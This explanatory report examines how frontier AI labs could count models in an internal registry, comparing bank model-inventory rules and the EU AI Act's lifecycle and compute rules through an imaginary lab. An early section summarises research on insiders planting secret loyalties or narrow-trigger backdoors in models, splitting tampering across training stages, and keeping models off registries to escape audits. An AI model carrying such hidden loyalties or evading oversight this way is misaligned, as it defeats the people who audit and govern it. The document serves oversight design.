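# What counts as a distinct model in a frontier AI lab's internal registry

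## What a lab produces when it trains a model, and why it would list it all

A frontier AI lab, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or DeepSeek, is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable yet built. A lab's registry is its own list of its models, with one entry for each thing it counts as a model. There is no agreed rule for what counts. By the time a lab announces one new model, it has usually saved hundreds or thousands of files, many of which could answer questions if someone loaded them. Some are early versions of the model on sale, and others are separate systems that nobody outside the company has heard of. The lab's safety staff, its board, outside auditors and governments depend on the registry to know what there is to oversee. If a capable system has no entry, a few insiders could use it without any overseer knowing it exists.

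### From one training run to many files

A lab trains a very large set of numbers called weights, or parameters. Together with the code to run them, the weights are the model as a file. The weights start out random, and training software repeatedly adjusts them so that the language model gets a little better at predicting the next token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word. The first and largest stage of training, the pretraining run, covers trillions of tokens and gives the model its general abilities.

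Engineers measure the work in FLOP, single arithmetic operations, and estimate a pretraining run at about six FLOP per parameter per token. Many large models use only part of their weights for any one token, so the estimate counts only these "active" parameters. The Chinese lab DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives 49 billion active parameters (out of 1.6 trillion) and 33 trillion training tokens for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger of the two models it covers. That comes to roughly 10^25 FLOP.

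A run of that size takes weeks or months and machines fail along the way, so the lab saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals. Commercial labs seldom disclose how many they keep, but the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, publishes its Olmo models along with files from their training. According to *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026), Ai2 saves a checkpoint at least every 1,000 training steps and published 267 of them for one model.

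Every checkpoint can be run as a model, though it is weaker than its token count suggests. *EvoLM* (2025) compared models fully trained on 20 or 40 billion tokens with checkpoints taken at the same token counts in a 160-billion-token run. The checkpoints scored lower on general tasks and on mathematics. Labs normally make smaller adjustments to the weights towards the end of a run, which lets them settle, and a mid-run checkpoint has not been through this phase. A lab can run the phase later, so an old checkpoint is still useful.

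Many labs insert another stage, midtraining, between pretraining and the later stages, using more specialised text such as code and mathematics. The term has no standard definition, so *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) supplies its own. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), which scores developers on how much they disclose, acknowledges that they name and divide the stages differently. A rule of one entry per stage would therefore give different totals at two labs that did the same work but divided it differently. A model file can also descend from two others. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that, for its 32-billion-parameter model, Ai2 ran midtraining twice in parallel on 100 billion tokens each, merged the resulting weights, and used test scores to choose the final checkpoints.

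The next step is fine-tuning, which is further training of existing weights to change behaviour or add skills. The model can learn by imitating good answers, from comparisons between better and worse ones, or through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and the software strengthens whatever led to success. Each step can produce its own usable weights. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a release with separate checkpoints from six stages, three before fine-tuning and three within it. A lab can also train several models from one base. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows three lines of training from the same 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base, one for explicit reasoning, one for conversation and one that goes straight to reinforcement learning. Any set of weights derived from another set in the same lab is a variant. A model's lineage is the record of which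 weights, and which models' outputs, it was made from.

Once a lab has pretrained a model, a small team can often turn it into a substantially different one with a small fraction of the original compute. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, put the shared base of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 at 1.12 million hours of processor time. The conversational version took another 7,128 hours, about 0.6% more, and the reasoning version took about 9% more.

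A helpful-only version of a model follows instructions but has not had the training that makes a model refuse harmful ones. Labs make such versions for good reasons, chiefly to measure what a model could do for a malicious user if its refusals failed. They deserve particular attention from an overseer because a malicious insider would want them more than any other version.

As release approaches, the lab produces several near-final versions, called release candidates, and picks one. Staff start using models before that choice is made. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes companies using their most advanced models in-house for weeks or months before release, and cites Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which staff had for at least six weeks before the public announcement. Using a model for real work inside the company that built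 it is called internal deployment, whether or not outsiders can use the model too. Training can also continue after release. After Ai2 published its Olmo 3 reasoning model, it continued the best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days and released the result as a second model, Olmo 3.1.

DeepSeek made DeepSeek-V4-Pro less directly. From the pretrained base, it trained separate specialists in mathematics, coding, tool use and other domains, and further specialists for different lengths of reasoning. It then combined more than ten specialists into a single model by distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The student wrote its own answers, and at every token the software compared the student's probabilities for the next token with those of the teachers and adjusted the student to reduce a weighted sum of the differences. DeepSeek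 also trained the model to work with quantised weights, which are stored as less precise numbers so that the model costs less to run. A large part of the network uses four-bit numbers. Users see only the final model, but DeepSeek stored at least a dozen sets of weights to make it.

Morrison and colleagues found that 82.2% of the computing time in the Olmo 3 project went to trial settings, comparisons and failed runs. The share was above 91% in every stage after pretraining. They also cite an estimate, based on financial disclosures, that final training runs use only 10–23% of research and development compute at three major AI companies. Trial runs also leave weights behind unless somebody deletes them.

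### Weights, systems and product names

Customers rarely use a model's weights alone. The lab combines them with a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), tools such as a web browser, and safeguards such as filters that block dangerous requests. Engineers can change any of these without changing the weights, and the effect on behaviour may be large. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a "Think Max" mode, for which DeepSeek adds a paragraph demanding exhaustive reasoning to the system prompt. DeepSeek lists this mode's scores beside those of rival models under the name DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Max, although the mode uses the same weights as DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

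Product names can also mislead in the other direction. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce briefly barred foreign access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *Under the Radar*, a briefing from the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group that supports the administration, describes Fable as a version of Mythos with reduced capabilities in cybersecurity, biology and some other fields. An outsider could not tell from the names whether the reduction was in the weights or in the safeguards. According to a reportedly leaked text, the order covered only those two names and no successor. Some reports said that a successor to Mythos finished training later that month, outside the controls.

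A registry of product names would have the same gap. A registry of weights would close it, but readers would still need to know which safeguards apply to each set of weights, since the same weights pose very different risks with and without a filter.

### Why completeness matters

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives the most direct reason for listing everything. People who seized power in the past needed many others to cooperate, and soldiers or officials could refuse. AI able to do their work would remove that check. A few insiders at a lab could exploit this by gaining exclusive access to a model much stronger than anything their opponents have, or by building a hidden loyalty into a model that others come to rely on, perhaps in government or the armed forces, so that it serves the insiders when they try to seize power. The paper recommends audits, among other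 measures, to catch such schemes early.

No plot of this kind has come to light at a lab, and the argument is about what could happen, but the conditions it depends on are less hypothetical. One of them is exclusive access. The America First Policy Institute estimates that in early 2026 the models only staff could use were about two months ahead of the public frontier. This gap is normal and mostly has mundane causes, such as the time it takes to train refusals and cut running costs, but it means a small group routinely has the strongest AI in existence.

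The evidence on whether audits can detect secret loyalties is mixed. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* defines one as an orientation towards advancing a particular actor's interests that somebody has deliberately given a model without disclosing it to users and auditors. It reports an experiment by Lamerton and Roger (2026), who trained narrow loyalties into small open models. Auditors who could only question the models failed to tell them from normal ones under realistic conditions, and asking a model outright never worked, even when the auditors knew the loyalty's broad structure. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* is more optimistic, and supposes that this sort of audit could probably catch a secret loyalty today, though perhaps not for long. The two views may be compatible, because a loyalty that appears only under a narrow trigger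 gives a questioner much less to find than one that affects all of the model's behaviour.

Both works give reasons to keep fuller records. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* warns that an attacker could split the tampering between pretraining and fine-tuning so that each stage looks innocent by itself. An auditor can look for the connection between the stages with the checkpoints from before and after a stage and the data used in between, but not with the finished model alone. Forethought raises the possibility that defenders can win only if the lab has recorded all its training data. If so, the lab would have to set up its record-keeping well before it needed the records.

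None of this helps with a model the auditor has never heard of. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) grades audits into four levels. At the lowest, auditors spend a few weeks testing one system and take the company's statements largely on trust. At the second, they spend months, see internal documents and interview staff. The paper recommends the lowest level as a baseline for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies, but says that neither can detect undisclosed training runs or undisclosed systems. Only the two upper levels could, by checking the company's account against its computing records, and those were not yet feasible when the paper appeared in January. So under the audits now available, an insider can keep a model private by leaving it off the list, without having to fool the auditor about how it behaves.

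### The case against listing every file

If the lab followed this reasoning to its limit, it would register every checkpoint and every failed experiment. The most obvious objection is that the list would be too long for anyone to read. If four-fifths of the computing goes into trials, an overseer would have to find the few consequential models among thousands of abandoned ones, and listing a dangerous model there would be little better than leaving it out.

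Brundage and colleagues guess, with very high uncertainty, that an audit at their lowest level costs $300,000 to $600,000, and that one at the next level costs a million dollars or more. If every registry entry needed its own audit, examining the 200 checkpoints of a single run would cost at least $60 million, nearly all of it spent re-examining the same model. This is an objection to reviewing every checkpoint, but much less to recording each one, because the software that saves a checkpoint has the run's name and the time and can log both automatically for almost nothing.

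Security is the harder objection. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, call the unreleased models inside American labs a serious and overlooked vulnerability. A list of those models with their abilities and locations would tell a spy what to steal. But Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish the confidentiality of weights (protection from theft) from their integrity (freedom from secret or unauthorised changes), and they think integrity has had too little attention. To protect it, they want tamper-proof logs, programmes against insider threats, and auditable records of training data. Keeping fewer records makes theft harder, but it also makes sabotage easier.

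Labs can avoid some of this conflict. They can record a model's lineage and training compute without recording where the file is stored or how to open it. They can also set tiers of access to sensitive information, an arrangement that *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) favours for audit work generally. Somebody with full access could still leak the list, but that person is quite likely to be able to leak the weights already.

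Another way to keep the list short is to include only the most capable models. The America First Policy Institute wants companies to disclose any system, at whatever stage of development, that matches or beats their best existing system on a classified test, partly because a company could otherwise escape a rule by slightly altering a model. This would capture the models that matter most at the time of the test. But someone would first have to test each candidate, which requires a longer list of candidates, and cheap fine-tuning can raise a model above the threshold a week after it falls short.

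### An example lab

An imaginary lab with six artifacts, A to F, makes it possible to compare one way of counting with another.

| Artifact | What it is | Made from | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pretraining run with 1 trillion active parameters and 50 trillion tokens; 200 saved checkpoints | New weights | 3×10^26 FLOP |
| B | Helpful-only version | A | 10^23 FLOP |
| C | Released version, with a quantised copy | A | No figure assumed |
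| D | Student with 30 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens | New weights; C wrote 2 trillion of the tokens | 2.7×10^24 FLOP |
| E | Research agent that only staff use | B | 10^25 FLOP |
| F | Second pretraining run, stopped early; the lab kept its last checkpoint | New weights | 1.2×10^26 FLOP |

The figures for A and D use the rule of six FLOP per active parameter per token. B used one three-thousandth of A's compute. The further training that turned B into E used a thirtieth of A's compute, which is about as much as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's entire pretraining run. F stopped at two-fifths of A's compute, still far more than D used.

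If A's finished weights are the last of its 200 checkpoints, the lab holds 206 sets of weights. A registry with an entry for each would be complete, but nearly all the entries would be successive checkpoints of A. A registry limited to products on sale would include C but omit E, which started from weights with no refusal training, gained a great deal of extra skill, and has no users outside the lab.

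## Bank model inventories: a separate entry for whatever needs separate validation

Banks had to decide what counts as one model well before AI labs did. A large bank uses statistical models to judge loan applications, value securities and work out how much capital it needs against losses. In 2011, American supervisors told each bank to keep a firm-wide list of its models, called a model inventory. Under their rule, a version of a model got its own entry if it needed its own validation, meaning a critical check that the model is sound and fit for its job. Files and computing power were not part of the rule.

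Bank rules don't apply to AI labs, but banks worked with this one for fifteen years, and a lab that copied it would probably have some of the same difficulties.

### The official texts

The Federal Reserve, which is the US central bank, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* in 2011. The guidance, usually called SR 11-7, defined a model as a "quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". The inputs could include expert opinion, but the output had to be numerical. A model had three parts: one supplied data and assumptions, another did the calculation, and the last turned the result into information managers could use.

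On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced that guidance with the text attached to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new definition covers only "complex" methods. It leaves out simple arithmetic, such as ordinary spreadsheet sums, and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. The agencies also excluded generative AI, which includes language models, and agentic AI, which acts on a user's behalf, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". They expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. The OCC's bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the agency's handbook booklet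 on the subject.

The British rule has changed much less. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, addressed *SS1/23* (2023) to firms with permission to calculate their capital requirements using their own models. The statement took effect on 17 May 2024 and remains in force. The Authority's *LIAF01/26* (2026) clarified in April 2026 that compliance is not a condition of getting that permission, and that newly approved firms have 12 months to comply. It did not change the inventory rules. The full text of the statement, the Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks*, has nearly the same definition of a model as the American guidance of 2011, except that the output can be qualitative. A system that produces a written judgement could therefore count as a model under the British rule when its status under the American guidance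 was doubtful.

The inventory rules differ more than the definitions do.

| | US, 2011 to April 2026 | US, since April 2026 | UK, since May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models on the list | In use, under development for use, or recently retired | In use or under development | In use, under development for use, or decommissioned |
| Keeper of the firm-wide list | A specific party within the bank | No rule | No named keeper; each model's owner answers for its entry |
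| Variations of a model | Separate entry, with cross-references, if a variation warrants separate validation | No rule | No rule |
| Contents of an entry | Purpose, products, actual or expected use, and restrictions; inputs, component models and outputs; whether the model works properly, its last update and any exceptions to policy; people responsible; validation dates and how long the model should stay valid | Enough information to understand the model's risks | Purpose, with intended and actual use compared; conditions in which the model should perform acceptably; assumptions and limitations; validation findings and unfinished repairs; validators' names and dates |

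In 2011, American supervisors told banks to validate any redeveloped model, and any material change in a model's structure or technique, before using it. This was the closest they came to spelling out which variations warrant a separate validation. Suppose a bank has a model that predicts mortgage defaults. If the bank re-estimates the same formula with another year of data, most of the earlier validation still holds and one entry may be enough. If it adapts the model to credit cards, the evidence from mortgages no longer shows that the model works, so the new version needs its own validation and its own entry.

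A bank could list a model in its inventory before validating it. The 2011 list of inventory contents included planned validations as well as completed ones, and it covered models still under development. A bank that followed it would therefore have had a record of each model while the model was still unproven, when a record is most useful to an overseer.

The British text is the most demanding on retired models because it sets no time limit on "decommissioned", whereas the American supervisors wanted only those "recently" retired and did not say how recently. The Prudential Regulation Authority wants the records kept because the reasons for dropping a model can help the people who build the next one, and because the bank may want to run the old model as a "challenger" to compare with the new one. A bank can do that only if the retired model still runs, and an AI model can also still be run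 from its old weights.

The separate-validation test stopped being official advice for American banks in April 2026, but they may keep it as a custom, and many probably will. *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, describes the new guidance as giving banks considerable discretion, and suggests that they can take it as support for the tailored programmes they already run.

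### Disputes over what belongs on the list

The supervisors plainly thought banks might have left models off their inventories, though these texts include no figures on how many. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC told each bank's internal auditors to assess whether its model inventory was accurate and complete. They also made model owners, the staff accountable for a model's use and performance, responsible for promptly identifying new or changed models.

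Part of the difficulty was the 2011 definition of a model. According to Sullivan & Cromwell, it could cover a wide range of quantitative tools, especially because the supervisors' examples of what models do included "informing business decisions". Some banks were unsure whether the full set of obligations applied to particular tools. The 2026 revision excludes some of these tools, and the firm thinks the agencies meant to reduce the number of systems covered.

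Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority dealt with the same borderline differently. Under its principles, a bank should consider applying the relevant controls to a complex rule-based method that materially affects business decisions, even if the method is not a model. This makes the definition matter less, since a spreadsheet used for large decisions can come under scrutiny whatever the bank calls it.

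There was some confusion in Britain too about which firms the principles cover. A month after they took effect, an opinion article on the website of UK Finance, the banking trade association, warned firms that they might be in for "a nasty surprise" if they thought the principles did not apply to them. The author had thought the principles might cover only banks with approved capital models, but then asked technical officers at the Bank of England, who gave a broader answer. This is one person's account, and it does not show how many models were missing.

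The legal uncertainty mattered financially because, under the 2011 guidance, a tool that counted as a model needed documentation, independent validation and, as Sullivan & Cromwell note, a review at least once a year. This gave staff a reason to argue that their tool was not a model, or that their new version was only a minor variation. A lab would create the same incentive if every registry entry triggered weeks of safety testing. Engineers under pressure to ship would tend to conclude that the latest weights were much like the previous ones. They would often be right, which would make the exceptions harder to spot.

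### The example lab under the validation test

For a lab, the nearest equivalent of validation is testing what a model can do, what it refuses to do, and whether it behaves as its developers intended. By this standard, a version needs its own entry if the test results for the most similar model would not hold for it. Labs have their own rules about when a changed model needs new tests.

Artifact A, the big pretraining run, gets one entry, which the lab should open when the run starts, since models under development belong on the list. The 199 intermediate checkpoints stay inside that entry as long as they serve only as backups. If a researcher uses checkpoint 150 or trains something else from it, that checkpoint needs its own entry, because it now has a separate use and test results from the finished weights may not hold for it.

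B, the helpful-only version, gets its own entry even though it took very little compute to make. Tests of the released version, C, might show that it refuses to help with a biological weapon. Those results would be misleading about B, which will try to help. The best argument for the validation test is that a rule based on training compute could easily miss B.

C also gets an entry, but its quantised copy is a borderline case. Less precise weights can change a model's answers, though usually not by much. The Federal Reserve and OCC recommended running the old and new versions of an adjusted model side by side and comparing both with actual outcomes. A lab could similarly put C and the copy through the same tests and keep them under one entry if the results agree. But it would then have to test the copy to decide whether the copy needs separate validation. The rule works best when that need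 is obvious in advance, and for small changes it depends on the judgement of whoever made them.

The student model D has new weights, so it is a separate model, but its entry might not mention C, the teacher model that wrote some of its training data. The 2011 inventory was supposed to list a model's inputs and any component models, which in a bank normally means whatever the model draws on when it runs. D does not use C when it runs, so its entry could be complete without naming C. The Prudential Regulation Authority provides a somewhat firmer basis for including C, because it wants the firm-wide list to show indirect as well as direct dependencies between models.

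The bank rule works best for E, the research agent that only staff use. Rules written around products on sale can overlook such a system, but most bank models are internal tools. The uses that the American supervisors named in 2011 included analysing business strategies, measuring risk and checking compliance with internal limits. A bank could not leave a model off its inventory just because customers never saw it. E also received a hundred times as much further training as B did, and it differs enough from B that an overseer could learn little about E from B's test results.

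F is the pretraining run that the lab stopped early. While the run continued, F was under development and belonged on all three lists. Once the lab abandoned it, F was neither under development nor in use, so it fell outside the current American description of an inventory. The 2011 guidance and the British principles would keep it only if "retired" or "decommissioned" can describe a model that never entered service, which neither text settles. This hardly matters for a bank, because an abandoned loan model is unlikely to hurt anyone. It matters more for a frontier lab, because F's last checkpoint took 44 times as much compute as D, and anyone with access could resume its training.

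The test therefore reduces the lab's 206 sets of weights to six entries while F is running, or seven if the quantised copy behaves differently from C. After F stops, a lab following the current American wording could list only five entries without deleting any weights.

### Where the analogy breaks down

Under the 2011 guidance, development of a bank model normally starts from a clear statement of purpose, such as predicting mortgage defaults. The validator later compares the model with that statement, and the inventory records both. A checkpoint may have no purpose except as a backup, and no owner except the team whose software saved it. Until someone loads it for use, which could be an hour or a year later, it is not clear what purpose a validator would validate it for.

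A lab could deal with this by reviewing what a set of weights can do, regardless of anyone's plans for it. This review would differ from a bank's, because bank supervisors define model risk as harm from decisions based on wrong or misused outputs. By that definition, an accurate model used as intended poses little risk. In a lab, the model that works best may be the one that would do the most damage if misused. E could pass every quality check as a research assistant and still be the artifact an overseer should worry about most.

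Another difference is that banks rely on a model's owner to report it. The Prudential Regulation Authority holds owners accountable for ensuring that their models are in the inventory and that the information is up to date. This is sensible if models are usually missing because someone was busy or misread the definition. It fails against the insiders described in the coup scenario, who would be hiding the models they were supposed to report. American supervisors told banks' internal auditors, the third line of defence after model owners and risk-control staff, to assess whether the inventory was complete, but gave them no method for finding a model that nobody had reported. An auditor at a lab would have to start from records that the model's owner does not control, such as records of storage and computing use.

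In one respect the bank definition suits AI better than a list of weight files would, because its three parts describe a working system, including its inputs and how the results reach people. In a lab's system, the weights are only the part that calculates, and the system prompt, tools and safety filters belong to the other parts. C has the same weights with or without its filters, but tests of the filtered version would not hold for the unfiltered one, so the bank rule would give them separate, cross-referenced entries. Taken literally, the rule might also require a new entry after every substantial rewrite of the system prompt. One entry for each set of weights, with its configurations listed underneath, would be more manageable.

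The British principles also contain a partial precedent for a long training run. Some bank models are "dynamic", meaning they recalibrate themselves as new data arrive. The Prudential Regulation Authority says firms should test for material changes that build up over time, as well as reviewing individual adjustments, and should compare the model's output before and after with real outcomes. A lab could handle A the same way, with a single entry and new tests whenever the model has improved enough since the last round. The comparison is imperfect because generally only the latest version of a dynamic bank model is in service, while all 200 of A's checkpoints remain available to run.

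American bank supervisors have not applied the old framework to modern AI. When they excluded generative and agentic systems in April 2026, the OCC said the agencies planned to ask the public for information on how banks use them. Later in the year it gave its examiners a separate framework for such systems, which it calls "Super Intelligence" in line with an executive order from October. The framework (OCC, 2026) starts from the actions a bank permits a system to take, and suggests stronger controls where failure would have worse consequences. It gives less weight to technical sophistication. A simple rule-following agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents.

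That approach is reasonable for a bank, which usually cares about the task at hand, but it would be a poor way to compile a lab's registry. If the lab described E as an internal drafting assistant, an examiner using this approach might rate it as low risk, which would fit that task. However, someone with access to the weights could give E a different task in minutes, and the registry would still show the original one.

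Banks have a better way to limit the work involved. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects firms to rate every model for importance and complexity, and to use the rating to decide how much validation it gets. The Federal Reserve accepts that a bank may do little more with an immaterial model than identify it, monitor its performance, and watch for conditions that would make it material. A lab could treat F's last checkpoint this way, with an entry of a few lines recording that the weights exist, that nobody is using them, and that anyone who wants to resume the training must first tell the registry's keeper.

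## The European Union's rule: one large pretraining run, one model

The European Union treats everything a company makes from one large pretraining run as a single model, however many versions the company sells and however much they differ. A lab with hundreds of weight files may therefore have only two or three models under this rule. The old American bank rule instead gave a version of a model its own inventory entry if that version needed its own validation.

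The rule interprets the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force in August 2024. The Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, roughly a company that develops a model able to do a wide range of tasks and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The provider must document the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. If the model has "systemic risk", a category meant for the most advanced models, the provider must also test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

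These duties apply to each model separately, so a lab needs to know what counts as one model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives the official definition. The Commission, the EU's executive body, is the only authority that enforces this part of the Act, and it does so through its AI Office.

### When a model's life begins

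The Act's preamble says providers of systemic-risk models should manage the risks throughout the model's "lifecycle". Paragraphs 22 to 24 of the European Commission's guidelines define when that lifecycle starts and what it includes. The Commission acknowledges that distillation, quantisation and the merging of weights make it hard to say where one model ends, so it reads the word "model" broadly. The lifecycle begins when the large pretraining run starts, and it includes everything the provider later develops from that run, or has others develop on its behalf, both before and after release.

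A footnote defines the large pretraining run as one that uses a large amount of data to build general capabilities, and notes that smaller experimental runs may come first. The Commission gives no minimum size, so a lab has some room to argue about which of its runs qualify.

The provider therefore draws up technical documentation once for each model on the market and keeps it up to date. It also assesses systemic risk continuously, with more thorough reviews at regular intervals and before key decisions. When it releases a new version of a model, it adds to the existing documentation, whereas a narrower rule might have required a new set.

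The law firm Orrick compared the Commission's final guidelines with the consultation draft. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the final text is more explicit that the original provider's later work on a model never creates a new model, even when the provider fine-tunes it for a specialised purpose.

The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. It also promised to review them as technology and practice changed, though the July 2025 text still appears to be current. The web page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) is dated 18 July 2025, and the same document was still available there in late August 2026. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act itself through a package called the Digital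 Omnibus. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary of the package, lists no changes to the lifecycle rule.

### A different test for outsiders

The lifecycle rule covers only the original provider. If another company trains the model further, the European Commission treats that company as the provider of a new model only if the change is significant. The rough criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into training the original.

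An outsider often cannot find out or estimate how much compute the original took. The Commission then substitutes a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP otherwise. It starts to regard a language model as general-purpose at roughly 10^23 FLOP, which is why it uses that figure.

The test is relative because training on a given amount of text takes more compute for a larger model. A fixed limit would therefore cover modest changes to large models and miss bigger changes to small ones. The Commission expects few modifications to reach the one-third threshold at present and describes the criterion as mainly forward-looking. An outsider who reaches it has to document only the modification and the data used for it. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new one does too, and the outsider takes on all the systemic-risk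 duties.

Suppose the example lab published the weights of A, its big pretraining run. An outsider would need more than 10^26 FLOP of further training to make a new model from them. Repeating the work that turned B, the helpful-only version, into E, the research agent, would take only 10^25 FLOP, too little to qualify. The lab itself could train A for another 2×10^26 FLOP and still have the same model, even though the same training by an outsider would produce a new one.

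The two rules serve different purposes. The one-third test is used to decide who is responsible. The Commission reasons that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification by somebody else will change the risks, so the modifier should take over responsibility. When a lab modifies its own model, there is no doubt about who is responsible.

The one-third threshold is very high, though, as a measure of how much a model has changed. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), an early commentary from the law firm DLA Piper in Technology's Legal Edge, describes institutions that fine-tuned open models and quickly changed their capabilities materially. Their datasets were not particularly large, and they used nowhere near a third of the original compute. The lawyers are reporting their own experience and give no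 names or measurements, but their account fits the low cost of fine-tuning in the Olmo 3 project.

Many labs let customers fine-tune a model through an online service while the weights stay on the lab's machines, so it can be unclear whether the lab or the customer modified the model. The European Commission would judge such cases individually and suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor. On that view, a lab could host thousands of customers' versions that all count as its one original model.

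### What counts towards 10^25 FLOP

The threshold for systemic risk refers to "cumulative" training compute, and Annex A.1 of the guidelines explains what to add up. The European Commission generally wants providers to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes every operation that directly updates the weights, in both pretraining and fine-tuning. Compute used to generate synthetic training data also counts, unless the data are public. If a lab generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100, because it had to generate them all to select the ten. When a lab merges several sets of weights, or starts training from existing ones, it also adds the compute that produced them.

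Providers can leave out tests of the finished model and research that improved it only through what people learned. They can also leave out failed experiments in making synthetic data, the training of auxiliary models (such as one that scores answers during reinforcement learning), and the training of any teacher used in distillation. This could exclude much of the four-fifths of computing time that went to trials in the Olmo 3 project.

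The example lab's student model, D, shows how the rules work. Its 30 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens give

6 × (3×10^10) × (1.5×10^13) = 2.7×10^24 FLOP.

C, the released version of A, wrote 2 trillion of those tokens, and the lab did not publish them. Writing costs less per token than training, about two FLOP per active parameter, because the software runs the model without adjusting the weights. C has a trillion active parameters, like A, so its writing took

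2 × 10^12 × (2×10^12) = 4×10^24 FLOP.

D's total is 6.7×10^24 FLOP, about two-thirds of the threshold. Providers may estimate compute to within 30%, but D would still be below the threshold if its total were 30% higher. The total excludes A's pretraining, which took 3×10^26 FLOP, 45 times as much.

The result depends on details that have little to do with how dangerous D is. If C had written two drafts of every passage and the lab had kept the better one, the writing would have taken 8×10^24 FLOP and D's total would have been 1.07×10^25, over the threshold. If the lab had published C's text, it could have left out the compute used to write it and reported 2.7×10^24 for the same model.

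The Commission doesn't explain why it excludes the compute used to train the teacher. It may be because including it would put almost any student of a frontier model, however small, over the compute threshold. But a student can take on traits as well as skills from its teacher, and a compute figure that omits the teacher doesn't show an overseer where to look for those traits.

The threshold only creates a presumption. The Act also covers a model whose capabilities match those of the most advanced models, whatever its compute, and the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative. If D were nearly as good as C, the AI Office could still bring it into the category, provided it knew about D.

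### Before release

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Placing a model on the market usually means making it available in the EU for the first time, for example through a download, a chatbot or an interface for programmers. The European Commission also counts some internal uses as placing a model on the market, if they are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights in the EU.

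Yet the duty to notify the Commission can begin before training does. A provider must give notice within two weeks of a model meeting the systemic-risk threshold, or of learning that it will. Labs plan large runs and reserve processors in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before a run starts and to give notice at that point if the estimate is over 10^25 FLOP. If the estimate is lower, they should keep monitoring the total throughout the model's lifecycle. The lab would have to give notice for D if another 3.3×10^24 FLOP of training brought it to the threshold.

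The exemption and the early notice seem to conflict, since a model halfway through training is still in development. The Commission doesn't explain how they fit together. But when it discusses who should notify, it refers to providers training a model "with a view to placing the model on the market", which suggests that the duty depends on the lab's plans. On that reading, a lab gives notice early if it intends to sell the model, but may have no duty to do so if it intends to keep the model for research. An outsider would find it hard to prove what the lab intended.

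The notice is short. It must include the compute estimate, to two significant figures, and an explanation of how the provider arrived at it. The AI Office learns from this that a large run is happening, but little about what the lab will make from the run.

### Counting the example lab's models

| Artifact | Under the lifecycle rule | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A, with its 200 checkpoints | First model | Its lifecycle began when the pretraining run started |
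| B, the helpful-only version | Part of the first model | The lab made it from A |
| C, with its quantised copy | Part of the first model | The lab made it from A |
| D, the student | Probably a second model | It had a pretraining run of its own, but C wrote some of the data |
| E, the research agent | Part of the first model | The lab made it from B, and so from A |
| F, the run stopped early | A third model, at least while the run continued | It had a pretraining run of its own but never reached the market |

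The lab's 206 sets of weights therefore come to about three models, compared with six entries under the bank test while F was running.

D is the harder of the two doubtful cases. It started from new weights, and its run on 15 trillion tokens fits the European Commission's description of a large pretraining run, so it looks like a new model. But the Commission mentions distillation as one way a provider develops "a model", and D depends partly on C, which came from A's run. Annex A.1 excludes the teacher's training "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". The Commission evidently thinks a teacher and its student can be the same model, but it does not say when.

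Since C generated only 2 trillion of D's 15 trillion training tokens, the more natural reading is that D is a separate model. This would be much less clear for a student trained only on C's outputs. Treating D as separate would also benefit the lab, because a separate model below the threshold would normally have only the basic duties, whereas D would come under all the systemic-risk duties if it counted as part of A.

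F had a lifecycle, because its large pretraining run started. If the lab planned to release F, it should have notified the Commission before the run, since even the shortened run used twelve times the threshold. But the guidelines have no instructions for abandoned models. The research exemption covers models in use "before" they reach the market, and it is unclear whether that includes a model that nobody is using and that will never reach the market. If the lab later resumes training from F's last checkpoint, it has to add the 1.2×10^26 FLOP already used to the total, which it can only do if it kept a record of F.

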